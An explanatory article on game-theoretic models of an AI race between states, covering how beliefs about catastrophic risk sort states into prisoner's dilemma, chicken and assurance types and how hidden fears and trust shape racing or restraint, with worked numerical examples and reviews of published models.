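# AI racing when states do not know how much their rivals fear catastrophe

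## Why might one state see AI racing as chicken and another as a prisoner's dilemma?

In an AI race, two states each speed up the development of advanced artificial intelligence, giving up some safety, because neither wants to come second. Writers on the subject mostly have the United States and China in mind. Many of them think the states are racing to build artificial superintelligence, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. The first state to have such a system might gain a lasting military and economic lead. The developers might also lose control of the system, causing a catastrophe that would harm both states.

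Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model an AI race in several ways. The most familiar model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a payoff table of this kind in order to reject that case, and Abraham, Kavner and Moon make the comparison in the title of *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead see a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. A third model is chicken, in which each side would like to race but would rather give way than race against a determined opponent.

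Whether a state sees the AI race as chicken or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how it ranks the outcomes, and that ranking depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on how bad they think losing control would be, whether or not they are right. Two governments looking at the same technology can therefore be playing different games, and each may be unsure which one the other is playing.

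### Three games from four payoffs

Each state can either race, which means speeding up AI development at the expense of safety, or hold back. With two states, there are four possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the letters game theorists conventionally use for them: T for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for the "sucker" payoff. From one state's point of view, the outcomes are as follows.

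| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | R (mutual restraint) | S (holding back alone) |
| **State races** | T (racing alone) | P (mutual race) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the ranking from best to worst is T, R, P, S. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does. In the AI version, a state that races gets T instead of R if its rival holds back, and P instead of S if its rival also races. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and end up with P, although both would have preferred R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to follow this argument. A state with these preferences therefore does not need intelligence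 about its rival's state of mind, at least for this one choice.

Chicken takes its name from a contest between two drivers who head straight for each other. The one who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves both may die. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, use the game to describe deterrence between a would-be attacker and a state that threatens to retaliate. Their payoffs, from best to worst, are 1 for standing firm while the other side yields (T), 0 each if both yield (R), −1 for yielding alone (S), and −1,000 each if neither yields (P). The best choice is always the opposite of the rival's. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which each side plays a definite move and neither could gain by changing its own choice alone. In each of them one side races and the other gives way, and each side prefers the outcome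 in which its rival gives way.

A state with prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a state with chicken payoffs both rank racing alone first and mutual restraint second. They differ only on whether a mutual race is better or worse than holding back while the rival races ahead.

The remaining game is assurance, which many authors call the stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, and the other then gets nothing. The ranking is R, T, P, S. Mutual restraint now beats racing alone, so a state that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. A state that expects its rival to race will also race, because P is still better than S. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Both states prefer restraint, but they can still end up racing if each doubts the other. Katzke and Futerman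 call this structure a trust dilemma.

Two comparisons determine which of the three games a state faces. Comparing T with R shows what the state will do if it expects its rival to hold back, and comparing P with S shows what it will do if it expects its rival to race. Roussel and colleagues draw the same distinction with two thresholds for each state. One is how bad a catastrophe must look before the state pauses alongside a pausing rival, and the other is how bad it must look before the state pauses while its rival races on.

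### The same stakes with different fears

A numerical example can show how belief alone can move a state from one game to another. Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to a state, losing it −1, mutual restraint 0, and catastrophe −9. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning. These assumptions follow *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, which uses the nine-to-one ratio as one of its illustrations.

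The post uses one probability of catastrophe whether one side races or both do, but the example here uses two. The lone-race risk is the probability a state assigns to catastrophe if only one side races, whichever side that is. The mutual-race risk is the probability it assigns to catastrophe if both race. The states in the example all have the stakes given in the previous paragraph and differ only in these two beliefs.

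Take a state that puts the lone-race risk at 5% and the mutual-race risk at 10%. If it races alone, it wins with probability 95% and meets catastrophe with probability 5%:

T = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5

If it holds back while its rival races, it loses with probability 95%, and it still runs the 5% risk, because an uncontrolled system harms everyone:

S = 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−9) = −0.95 − 0.45 = −1.4

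If both race, the even chances of winning and losing cancel out, and what remains is the danger:

P = 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × (−9) = −0.9

When R is 0, the payoffs from highest to lowest are T, R, P, S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Repeating the calculation with other beliefs gives the other rankings.

| Type of state | Lone-race risk | Mutual-race risk | T | R | P | S | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
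| Hawkish | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.4 | T, R, P, S |
| Chicken | 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.4 | T, R, S, P |
| Assurance | 15% | 20% | −0.5 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.2 | R, T, P, S |
| Always holds back | 15% | 30% | −0.5 | 0 | −2.7 | −2.2 | R, T, S, P |

"Hawkish" describes how a state ranks the outcomes, not its temperament. The hawkish state in the table expects a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a mutual race and would much rather both sides held back. It races because it expects holding back alone to be even worse. The chicken state values every outcome the same way except a mutual race, which it thinks carries a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%. That difference alone lowers P from −0.9 to −1.8, below the −1.4 for holding back alone, so the chicken state gives way to a determined rival while the hawkish state races against anyone. "Dovish" covers any state that would hold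 back in some circumstances, and the chicken and assurance types are its two main kinds. The state in the bottom row holds back whatever its rival does. Two such states have no strategic problem to solve, a situation Roussel and colleagues call safe harmony.

Racing alone beats mutual restraint as long as the risk of catastrophe from a lone race is below 10%, though this threshold depends on the stakes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50%. By the post's arithmetic, the threshold is 50% only when catastrophe is no worse than losing the race, and it falls as catastrophe gets worse.

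Whether P or S is higher for a state depends on both risks. A state that puts the lone-race risk at 5% holds back against a racing rival once it puts the mutual-race risk above about 15.6%. For a state that puts the lone-race risk at 15%, the mutual-race risk has to exceed about 24.4%. The threshold rises because a state that holds back alone is still exposed to the danger of its rival's race, so the more dangerous it thinks a lone race is, the less safety it expects from holding back.

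A state can see the race as chicken only if it thinks a mutual race is more dangerous than a lone one. If it thought the two were equally dangerous, P would be better than S at any risk short of certain catastrophe. The LessWrong post uses a single probability for both, which is why it finds a prisoner's dilemma at low risk and a stag hunt at higher risk, with no chicken in between. If each racing project independently carried a 5% risk, the two together would carry just under 10%, which is almost exactly what the hawkish state in the table believes. To reach 20%, a state has to think that rivalry itself adds danger, more than a second project would on its own, for instance because each side skips precautions when it thinks the other is close behind.

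A government might fear the competition to build AI, or it might fear the technology itself. A government that fears the competition thinks a single careful developer would probably manage, but two developers in a hurry might well not. If this fear is strong enough, and the government has little fear of one state racing alone, it is the chicken type. A government that fears the technology thinks AI is dangerous in anyone's hands and only somewhat more dangerous in a race, which makes it the assurance type. Officials with either fear could give the same speech about the dangers of AI.

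### Why the assurance type belongs in the picture

The contrast between chicken and the prisoner's dilemma omits the assurance type, a state that fears the technology and reacts to its rival in the opposite way from the chicken type. If each type is certain that its rival is hawkish and will race, the chicken type stays out, because its payoff is −1.4 for staying out and −1.8 for racing. The assurance type races, because its payoff is −1.8 for racing and −2.2 for holding back. If each is certain that its rival will hold back, the assurance type also holds back, for a payoff of 0 rather than −0.5, while the chicken type races for a payoff of 0.5.

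Reassurance therefore works only on some worried states. An assurance type that fully believes its rival's promise of restraint will hold back too, whereas a chicken type will race. This is also why political scientists who study trust between states build their models on the assurance type. They define trust as the probability a state assigns to its rival being an assurance type rather than a hawkish one, and they mainly ask how low that probability can fall before a state that would prefer restraint gives up on it. That question would make little sense for a chicken type, which would exploit a trustworthy rival.

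### Types and Bayesian games

So far we have assumed that each state knows its rival's payoffs. In practice, a government knows its own fears but can only guess at its rival's, a kind of uncertainty that game theory long struggled to handle. A hawkish state can ignore this uncertainty, but it matters to the two main dovish types because their best choice depends on what the rival will do, and therefore on payoffs they don't know.

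The economist Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, described why games in which players don't know each other's payoffs seemed impossible to analyze. My choice depends on what I believe about your payoffs, what I think you believe about mine, what I think you think I believe about yours, and so on without end, so an analyst could never write down every layer. The problem was also of practical interest. The biographical entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* records that he and other prominent game theorists were consultants to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1966 to 1968.

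He solved this by imagining a lottery that takes place before the game begins. The lottery gives each player a "type", the private characteristics that determine its payoffs and what it knows. Each player sees only its own type, but both know the odds in the lottery. One shared set of probabilities then replaces the endless layers of guesses, because each player can use the odds to work out what its rival thinks. This turns uncertainty about which game is being played into uncertainty about a move that chance has already made, which game theorists knew how to handle.

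Harsanyi's types are broad and can include a player's tastes, resources, and beliefs about its physical and social surroundings. A state's belief about the risk of catastrophe fits this definition, and the types in the example above differ only in this belief.

A game set up this way is a Bayesian game. A strategy in it specifies an action for every type the player might be, such as "race if hawkish, hold back if an assurance type". It has to cover even the types the state does not have, because the rival cannot see which type it faces and must consider them all. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which every type of each player does as well as it can on average, given the other player's strategy and its own beliefs about the other player's type.

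To check for such an equilibrium in a simple case, suppose each state, whatever its own type, believes there is a 90% chance that its rival is the assurance type in the table and a 10% chance that it is hawkish. Suppose also that both states plan to race if hawkish and hold back if assurance. An assurance type that holds back gets 0 with probability 90% and −2.2 with probability 10%, an average of −0.22. If it raced instead, it would get −0.5 with probability 90% and −1.8 with probability 10%, an average of −0.63, so it does better by holding back. A hawkish type always does better by racing. Neither type gains by departing from the plan, so the plan is an equilibrium. How much more likely a hawkish rival could be before this stopped being true depends on the payoffs.

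This equilibrium is not the only one. If both states expect every type to race, the assurance type gets −1.8 from racing and −2.2 from holding back, so it races too. The same beliefs about types therefore support one equilibrium in which worried states hold back and another in which they race, and the definition of equilibrium does not rule out either.

The lottery that assigns fears to Washington and Beijing is only a modelling device. *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2023) distinguishes two readings of the same mathematics. In the first, a chance event occurs and each player sees only part of the result. In the second, the players are ignorant about each other without any chance event behind it. Doubt about a rival government's fears is of the second kind. The lottery's most demanding assumption is what Vonk and colleagues call the common prior, the single set of odds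 from which both players derive their beliefs. Two governments that barely talk to each other may not share one. Harsanyi also recognized this and extended his theory to players whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other, though this made the theory less simple.

### Hidden beliefs and hidden capabilities

Harsanyi's examples were mostly about resources. He described two firms that do not know each other's costs or finances, and an army that does not know how many firearms the other side has. His method treats hidden resources and hidden fears alike, because either leaves a player unsure of the other's payoffs, but they have different consequences in an AI race.

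A rival's capabilities affect a state's own payoffs. If the rival turns out to be far ahead, the state is less likely to win a mutual race, so its P falls. This can change the state's type. The chicken state in the table is assumed to have an even chance of winning. If that chance were three in four, its P would rise from −1.8 to −1.4, equal to S. With any better chance, it would become hawkish even though its view of the danger had not changed. Roussel and colleagues therefore use separate variables for the capability gap between the states and the cost of an uncontrolled system. The example here fixes the odds of winning at one half for the same reason.

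A state's prospects also depend on its rival's intentions, which determine how bad losing the race would be. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state whose rival may gain a decisive strategic advantage from powerful AI. The first state does not know whether the rival would use that advantage to violate the first state's sovereignty.

A rival's belief about catastrophe is different again. Whether Beijing puts the mutual-race risk at 10% or 20%, Washington's payoff from each of the four outcomes stays the same. The belief matters to Washington only because it helps to predict what Beijing will do. (This assumes that each government's estimate is settled. If Washington thought Beijing's fears rested on evidence it lacked, learning of them might change its own estimate, and then its payoffs as well.)

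Beliefs are also harder to observe than hardware. Data centres and chip purchases leave physical traces that a foreign government can at least try to measure, but it can infer a rival's estimate of catastrophic risk only from what the rival says and does. Governments may also have reason to mislead. A hawkish state facing an assurance type gains by sounding worried, because a rival that trusts it will hold back and leave it to race alone. If two chicken types face each other, each gains by sounding unworried, because a state will give way if it expects its rival to race whatever happens.

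## What do existing models of the AI race assume about each side's beliefs?

Most published models of the AI race leave out uncertainty about how much a rival fears catastrophe. Many give both sides the same estimate of the danger, so each can work out its rival's payoffs from its own. When players in a model lack information, what they don't know is usually the rival's capability. The models are still useful for studying hidden fears because they show where a state's belief about danger affects its decision.

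### One estimate of the danger for both sides

Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation modelled two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses either a baseline pace, which corresponds to holding back, or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which stands for catastrophic harms such as those from an uncontrolled system.

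| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | R = 0.5A + 0.5B | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **State races** | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c | P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A country that races while its rival holds back gains T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first term is the average gain from being more likely to finish first, and c is the loss from added danger. If the first term is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the assurance ranking.

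Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The gain from racing alone is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. If c is 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, and both sides can sustain restraint.

The countries choose at the same time, so neither sees the other's move, but they know everything else. Abraham and colleagues assume that both have the same information and so perceive the same risks and rewards. In the coordination game, a country may still race because it expects its rival to race, but it always knows what its rival would prefer. The same is true when Abraham and colleagues extend the game over many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. The longer the countries expect to wait for AGI, the more weight they give to the returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. This favors restraint if the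 baseline pace yields higher returns during the wait, but both countries still share the same forecast.

The 10% threshold in the earlier numerical example comes from an even simpler game of this kind. Let q be the probability of catastrophe, W the value of winning and D the size of the loss from catastrophe, with mutual restraint worth 0. Racing alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which falls below 0 once q exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, instead of nine times, the threshold would be 1%. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be. Fear of losing makes holding back alone worse for a state, but it cannot turn the state's coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

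The threshold depends heavily on how much a leader values winning. A leader who thought victory meant shaping the whole future, or who hoped superintelligence would greatly extend their own life, might value winning as much as they feared catastrophe, and would accept a much higher risk. Two governments could therefore agree on the probability of disaster but differ in how much risk they would accept. A model that uses the same W and D for both sides rules this out.

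### How bad losing control would be

The central parameter in Roussel and colleagues' model is C, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1 on the same scale, so a C of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good. A state that pauses takes no risk with its own system, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, which they warn are very uncertain.

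The two thresholds described earlier can be worked out for a pair of equally capable states. Assume, as Roussel and colleagues do for their main case, that the loser gets nothing and that there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins about 81.8% of the time. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state is therefore indifferent between pausing alongside its rival and racing ahead when

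0.5 = 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

which gives a C of about 1.6. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses wins only 18.2% of the time and remains exposed to the rival's system. It is indifferent between pausing and joining the race when

0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15C = 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C

which gives a C of about 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible combinations into four "worlds". For equally capable states, a C below 1.6 produces Preemption, in which both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it produces Trust, in which each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, it produces Safe Harmony, in which each pauses whatever the other does.

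The remaining world, Subversion, occurs only when there is a gap in capability. Suppose one state would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. By the same formulas, when C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses even if its rival races, and the laggard races even if the leader pauses. The leader is far enough ahead to slow down, while the laggard's only real hope of winning is to cut corners. To an outsider, the leader could look frightened and the laggard fearless, although both consider losing control equally bad.

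In the model, C is a fact about the world that both states know. Roussel and colleagues argue, however, that the perceived cost is rising. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, the 28-country Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence suggests that concern has spread, but it does not show that two rival governments share one estimate of the cost, or that either knows the other's estimate.

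Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs about C to future work, but their thresholds already show which states such beliefs would affect most. Against an equally capable rival, a state that puts C at 1 races and a state that puts it at 10 pauses, whatever the rival believes. A state that puts C at 5 should race if it knows its rival's figure is 1 and pause if it knows the figure is 10. If both put C at 5, either choice can be stable. Doubt about the rival's fears therefore matters to states that put C between 1.6 and 8.9.

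### Why chicken drops out

None of these models produces a chicken type, which requires a mutual race to be clearly more dangerous than a lone one. In the RAND payoffs, both kinds of race lower a country's payoff by c, so c cancels out and P exceeds S by (0.5 − x)(A − B). This difference is always positive, so every country worried enough to want mutual restraint is an assurance type.

Abraham and colleagues discuss chicken in an appendix, where they define it broadly as any game in which each country wants to do the opposite of the other. They find it only under conditions they consider unrealistic, such as a negative cost of acceleration. But they also note that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. In the numerical example above, let the cost be 1 if one country accelerates and 4 if both do. The payoffs become T = 7, R = 6, S = 3 and P = 2, which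 is chicken. The same happens whenever racing alone costs less than 2 and the second racer adds more than 2 to the cost. Chicken is therefore absent from the RAND model because the model assumes that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, catastrophe is slightly more likely when both states race than when only one does, because only the winner's precautions count and a pausing state sometimes wins. Between equally capable states, pausing against a racing rival lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, but it also lowers the pausing state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%. For positive values of C, their formulas never give the chicken ranking.

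*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion from the same cancellation. It models a state deciding whether to deploy AGI first or let its rival do so. If the system is safe, the leader takes nearly the whole prize, and if it is not, both states suffer the same loss. Because a state would suffer this loss whether it led or followed, the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. In what Tan calls a "suicide region", deploying has a negative expected value but is still better than following.

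That result holds only if mutual restraint is no longer available. Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating, whereas in the RAND model the countries choose before the race begins. In the terms used here, Tan compares racing with S and leaves out R. A larger catastrophe does make mutual restraint more attractive to a state that could still obtain it, and whether a state thinks it can depends on what it believes about its rival.

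### Believing in the prize without fearing the danger

Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), give a reason to doubt that hawkish types could exist, at least among well-informed governments. They argue that the case for racing assumes superintelligence would overpower even a superpower's armed forces. But losing control of a system that powerful would also threaten the existence of the state that built it. They add that a race could provoke a war between the great powers, and that even a controlled superintelligence could concentrate power dangerously within the winning country. A state would have to avoid all these dangers to win, and racing makes loss of control more likely by pushing developers to finish before they have adequate safeguards. A government that accepts the premise for racing should therefore prefer cooperation, and its only remaining problem is whether it can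 trust its rival.

This argument is stronger on the severity of a catastrophe than on its probability. A government could agree that losing control would be ruinous and still think its engineers would very probably avoid it. The types in the earlier numerical example disagreed only about probability. Katzke and Futerman give governments good reasons to raise their estimates, but a state planning its own policy still needs to know whether its rival finds those reasons convincing.

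A government may also think that the danger depends on who builds the system. Tan covers this in an extension where each state considers itself the safer developer. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying and D the loss from catastrophe. If a state expects its own system to be safe with probability π(self) and its rival's with probability π(rival), then leading is better than following by

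π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose V is 1, D is 9 and the cost of deploying is negligible. A state that gives itself a 95% chance of building a safe system, and its rival an 85% chance, prefers leading to following by 0.95 + 0.9 = 1.85. If it thought catastrophe twice as bad, the figure would rise to 2.75, so here greater fear makes the state keener to race.

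As evidence that people reason this way, Tan cites the leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who have all justified their companies' work by claiming that less careful or less democratic developers would otherwise win. Governments may think differently from company executives. Still, the extension adds fear of a rival's carelessness, which the distinction between fearing competition and fearing the technology does not cover. A state with that fear could speak sincerely about catastrophe and race because of that fear.

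In Tan's model, states hold different beliefs about safety, but neither has to guess what the other believes. Each compares leading with following using only its own estimates. Both can consider themselves the safer developer, in which case at least one is wrong, and the model has no stage at which either could learn this from the other.

### When the hidden fact is capability

Hidden capability was an early feature of these models. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled rival teams deciding how much safety to give up for speed. They found that a race between bitter enemies was more dangerous when the teams knew each other's capabilities than when each knew only its own. In their model, the team with the best performance was certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager generalized the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology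 Races* (2023) by adding luck.

Each of their states has a capability level set by chance and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety. The winner then uses the technology, and if its safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that harms everyone. A state gets 1 for winning safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. The parameter η stands for enmity, and at its maximum of 1, a safe win by the rival is as bad for a state as a disaster.

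Emery-Xu and colleagues use a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, to set how much a performance lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and about 98% when m is 20. They solve the game under three assumptions about information.

| Capability is | What each state knows | How it chooses safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Neither its own capability nor its rival's | Both choose the same level |
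| Private | Only its own | Stronger states choose more safety and weaker ones less |
| Public | Both | The choice depends on the gap between them |

Races with unknown capability are never more dangerous than races with private capability. A state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind does not know whether cutting corners would help, and it knows that its rival is equally unsure.

Making capabilities public reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. But states that turn out to be close cut safety sharply, because a small gain in speed could decide the race. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a leader with a gap of 0.9 chooses complete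 safety, while a leader with a gap of 0.3 chooses a safety level of one third, which leaves a two-thirds chance of disaster.

Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, measured by m. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the same findings, therefore limits the result from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to highly decisive races.

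Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and it learned that the Soviet Union had only four. With Sputnik, by contrast, the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated a small lead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Also, the main danger of the missile build-up was nuclear war, whereas disaster in the model comes from the technology itself.

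*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds another way that hidden capability can undermine restraint. It models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and suggests the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

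In both models, the players agree about the danger itself. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states know exactly how much safety they give up for speed, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms know how the risk grows as capabilities outrun safety research. The findings on openness therefore do not settle what would happen if states disclosed their fears. Learning that a rival is close behind helps a state judge how much speed it needs to win, while learning that the rival is frightened helps it predict how much speed the rival will choose.

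### A rival that might never stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a model with hidden types, comes closer to the problem of hidden fears. It starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the model, each of two firms develops its technology until it chooses to stop for good, and the risk of disaster lasts as long as either continues. When the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too, which is the assurance type's preference.

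The model then assumes that each firm suspects its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops racing. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. With low trust, the firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium, even if both are rational. With intermediate trust, there are equilibria in which they stop at once and others in which they race to disaster. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

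At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, because a firm that can quickly detect whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation instead of stopping first. A further improvement can restore that equilibrium.

A firm that never stops behaves much like a hawkish state, so this model captures a large part of what a worried government fears. But the crazy type races for no stated reason, not because of a belief about risk, and the rational firms all know the true risk. A hawkish state, which still prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, might accept an agreement that other states could enforce or change its policy after seeing new evidence, whereas the crazy type can do neither. The private type in *Demonstrating Restraint* concerns only how a state would treat its rival after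 winning, so it is not a belief about risk either.

### Making the belief itself private

The two models that deal most directly with states' willingness to hold back both leave out private beliefs, which their papers identify as something to add. Abraham and colleagues list incomplete information and differing perceptions as separate extensions. The distinction is useful because two governments can read the same evidence differently and each know how the other reads it, in which case each can still predict what the other will do. A government becomes uncertain about what its rival will do when it does not know how the rival has read the evidence.

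Roussel and colleagues likewise separate a state's belief about how bad losing control would be from its access to information about the other state's belief. They expect both to affect whether a pause is rational, but do not say in which direction. They do expect uncertainty about relative capability to make a pause stable in more cases.

A model of private beliefs could keep most of the RAND payoffs but give each country a private estimate of c. If it also allowed racing to do more harm when both countries race than when only one does, it would include both chicken and assurance types. Doubt about the rival could then push a worried state toward racing or toward restraint, because assurance types race when they expect their rival to race, while chicken types hold back.

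## How much distrust does it take to make a worried state race?

An assurance type would rather hold back, and it races only when it thinks its rival probably will. Political scientists studied states in this position long before anyone worried about AI. They wanted to know how two states that both preferred peace could end up in an arms race or a war, a problem they call the security dilemma.

### The security dilemma and the spiral model

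*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. No authority can enforce promises between states, so each arms to protect itself, and its neighbours see weapons that could threaten them. One of Jervis's examples is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own fleet could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

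A 1903 British army memo quoted by Jervis shows how a planner can reason towards a race. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, the two lines would cancel out and Britain would merely have wasted its money. The memo therefore favoured building. It never mentioned that neither side might build, and Jervis thinks this omission strongly biased the analysis. An assurance type that leaves out mutual restraint in this way compares only P with S, so it will race.

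Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds itself, and complains that Jervis never spelled out its elements in the 1976 book that made the idea famous. In a security dilemma spiral, one state arms out of fear. Its rival sees the arms but not the fear, reads them as hostile, and arms in response. The first state knows its own motives were defensive, so it may take the response as unprovoked, grow more afraid, and arm further.

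Jervis attributed some of this to psychology and errors of judgment. But states can fuel competition by trying to protect themselves, even if they make no mistakes. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model.

### Kydd's trustworthy and untrustworthy states

Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) turned the spiral model into a Bayesian game. Each state in the game is either greedy or interested only in security, and each receives private, fallible intelligence about which kind its rival is. A state is therefore unsure of both its rival's aims and how much its rival fears it. Kydd found that a military build-up can give a rival good reason to be more afraid, even if neither side is biased.

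*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) distinguishes two types of state. Trustworthy states, which correspond to the assurance type, would rather return cooperation than exploit it, while untrustworthy states, which correspond to the hawkish type, would rather exploit it. Even a trustworthy state will cooperate only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to be trustworthy too.

In Kydd's Cold War examples, an untrustworthy state wants to expand. A hawkish state in an AI race may have no such ambition, but may think that racing alone is safe enough to be better than mutual restraint. A government that distrusts its rival in this sense suspects that the rival worries too little about AI.

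### The minimum level of trust

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the standard version of the model. Two states each make one choice, at the same time. Each state is either an assurance type or a hawkish type, and each knows the probability its rival assigns to its being hawkish.

Let p be the probability that the rival races. An assurance type that holds back can expect (1 − p)R + pS, and one that races can expect (1 − p)T + pP. Holding back is at least as good when

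(1 − p)(R − T) ≥ p(P − S)

The left side is the expected cost of racing against a rival that would have held back, and the right side is the expected cost of holding back against a rival that races. Solving for p gives the most doubt the state can tolerate:

p ≤ (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

For the assurance type in the earlier numerical example, R − T is 0.5 and P − S is 0.4, so the state will hold back only if p is at most 5/9, or about 56%. A hawkish rival always races. If an assurance rival would hold back, p is the probability that the rival is hawkish, so the state needs a trust of at least 4/9, or about 44%, to hold back. In the earlier Bayesian equilibrium example, the states trusted each other at 90%, well above this minimum.

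Now suppose two assurance types each see only a 40% chance that the other is also an assurance type. Even if each is sure that an assurance rival would hold back, it expects 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−2.2) = −1.32 from holding back and 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × (−1.8) = −1.28 from racing. Racing is slightly better, and its advantage would grow if the state also doubted that an assurance rival would hold back. Both therefore race in every equilibrium, and each gets −1.8, whereas each would have got 0 if both had held back.

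Neither state in this example is hostile or has reasoned badly, and restraint would have been an equilibrium if each had known the other's type. This is the basic case in which uncertainty alone produces a race. If trust were 50% instead of 40%, holding back would be worth −1.10 and racing −1.15, so restraint would be possible. The switch is this abrupt because all worried states in the model have the same payoffs.

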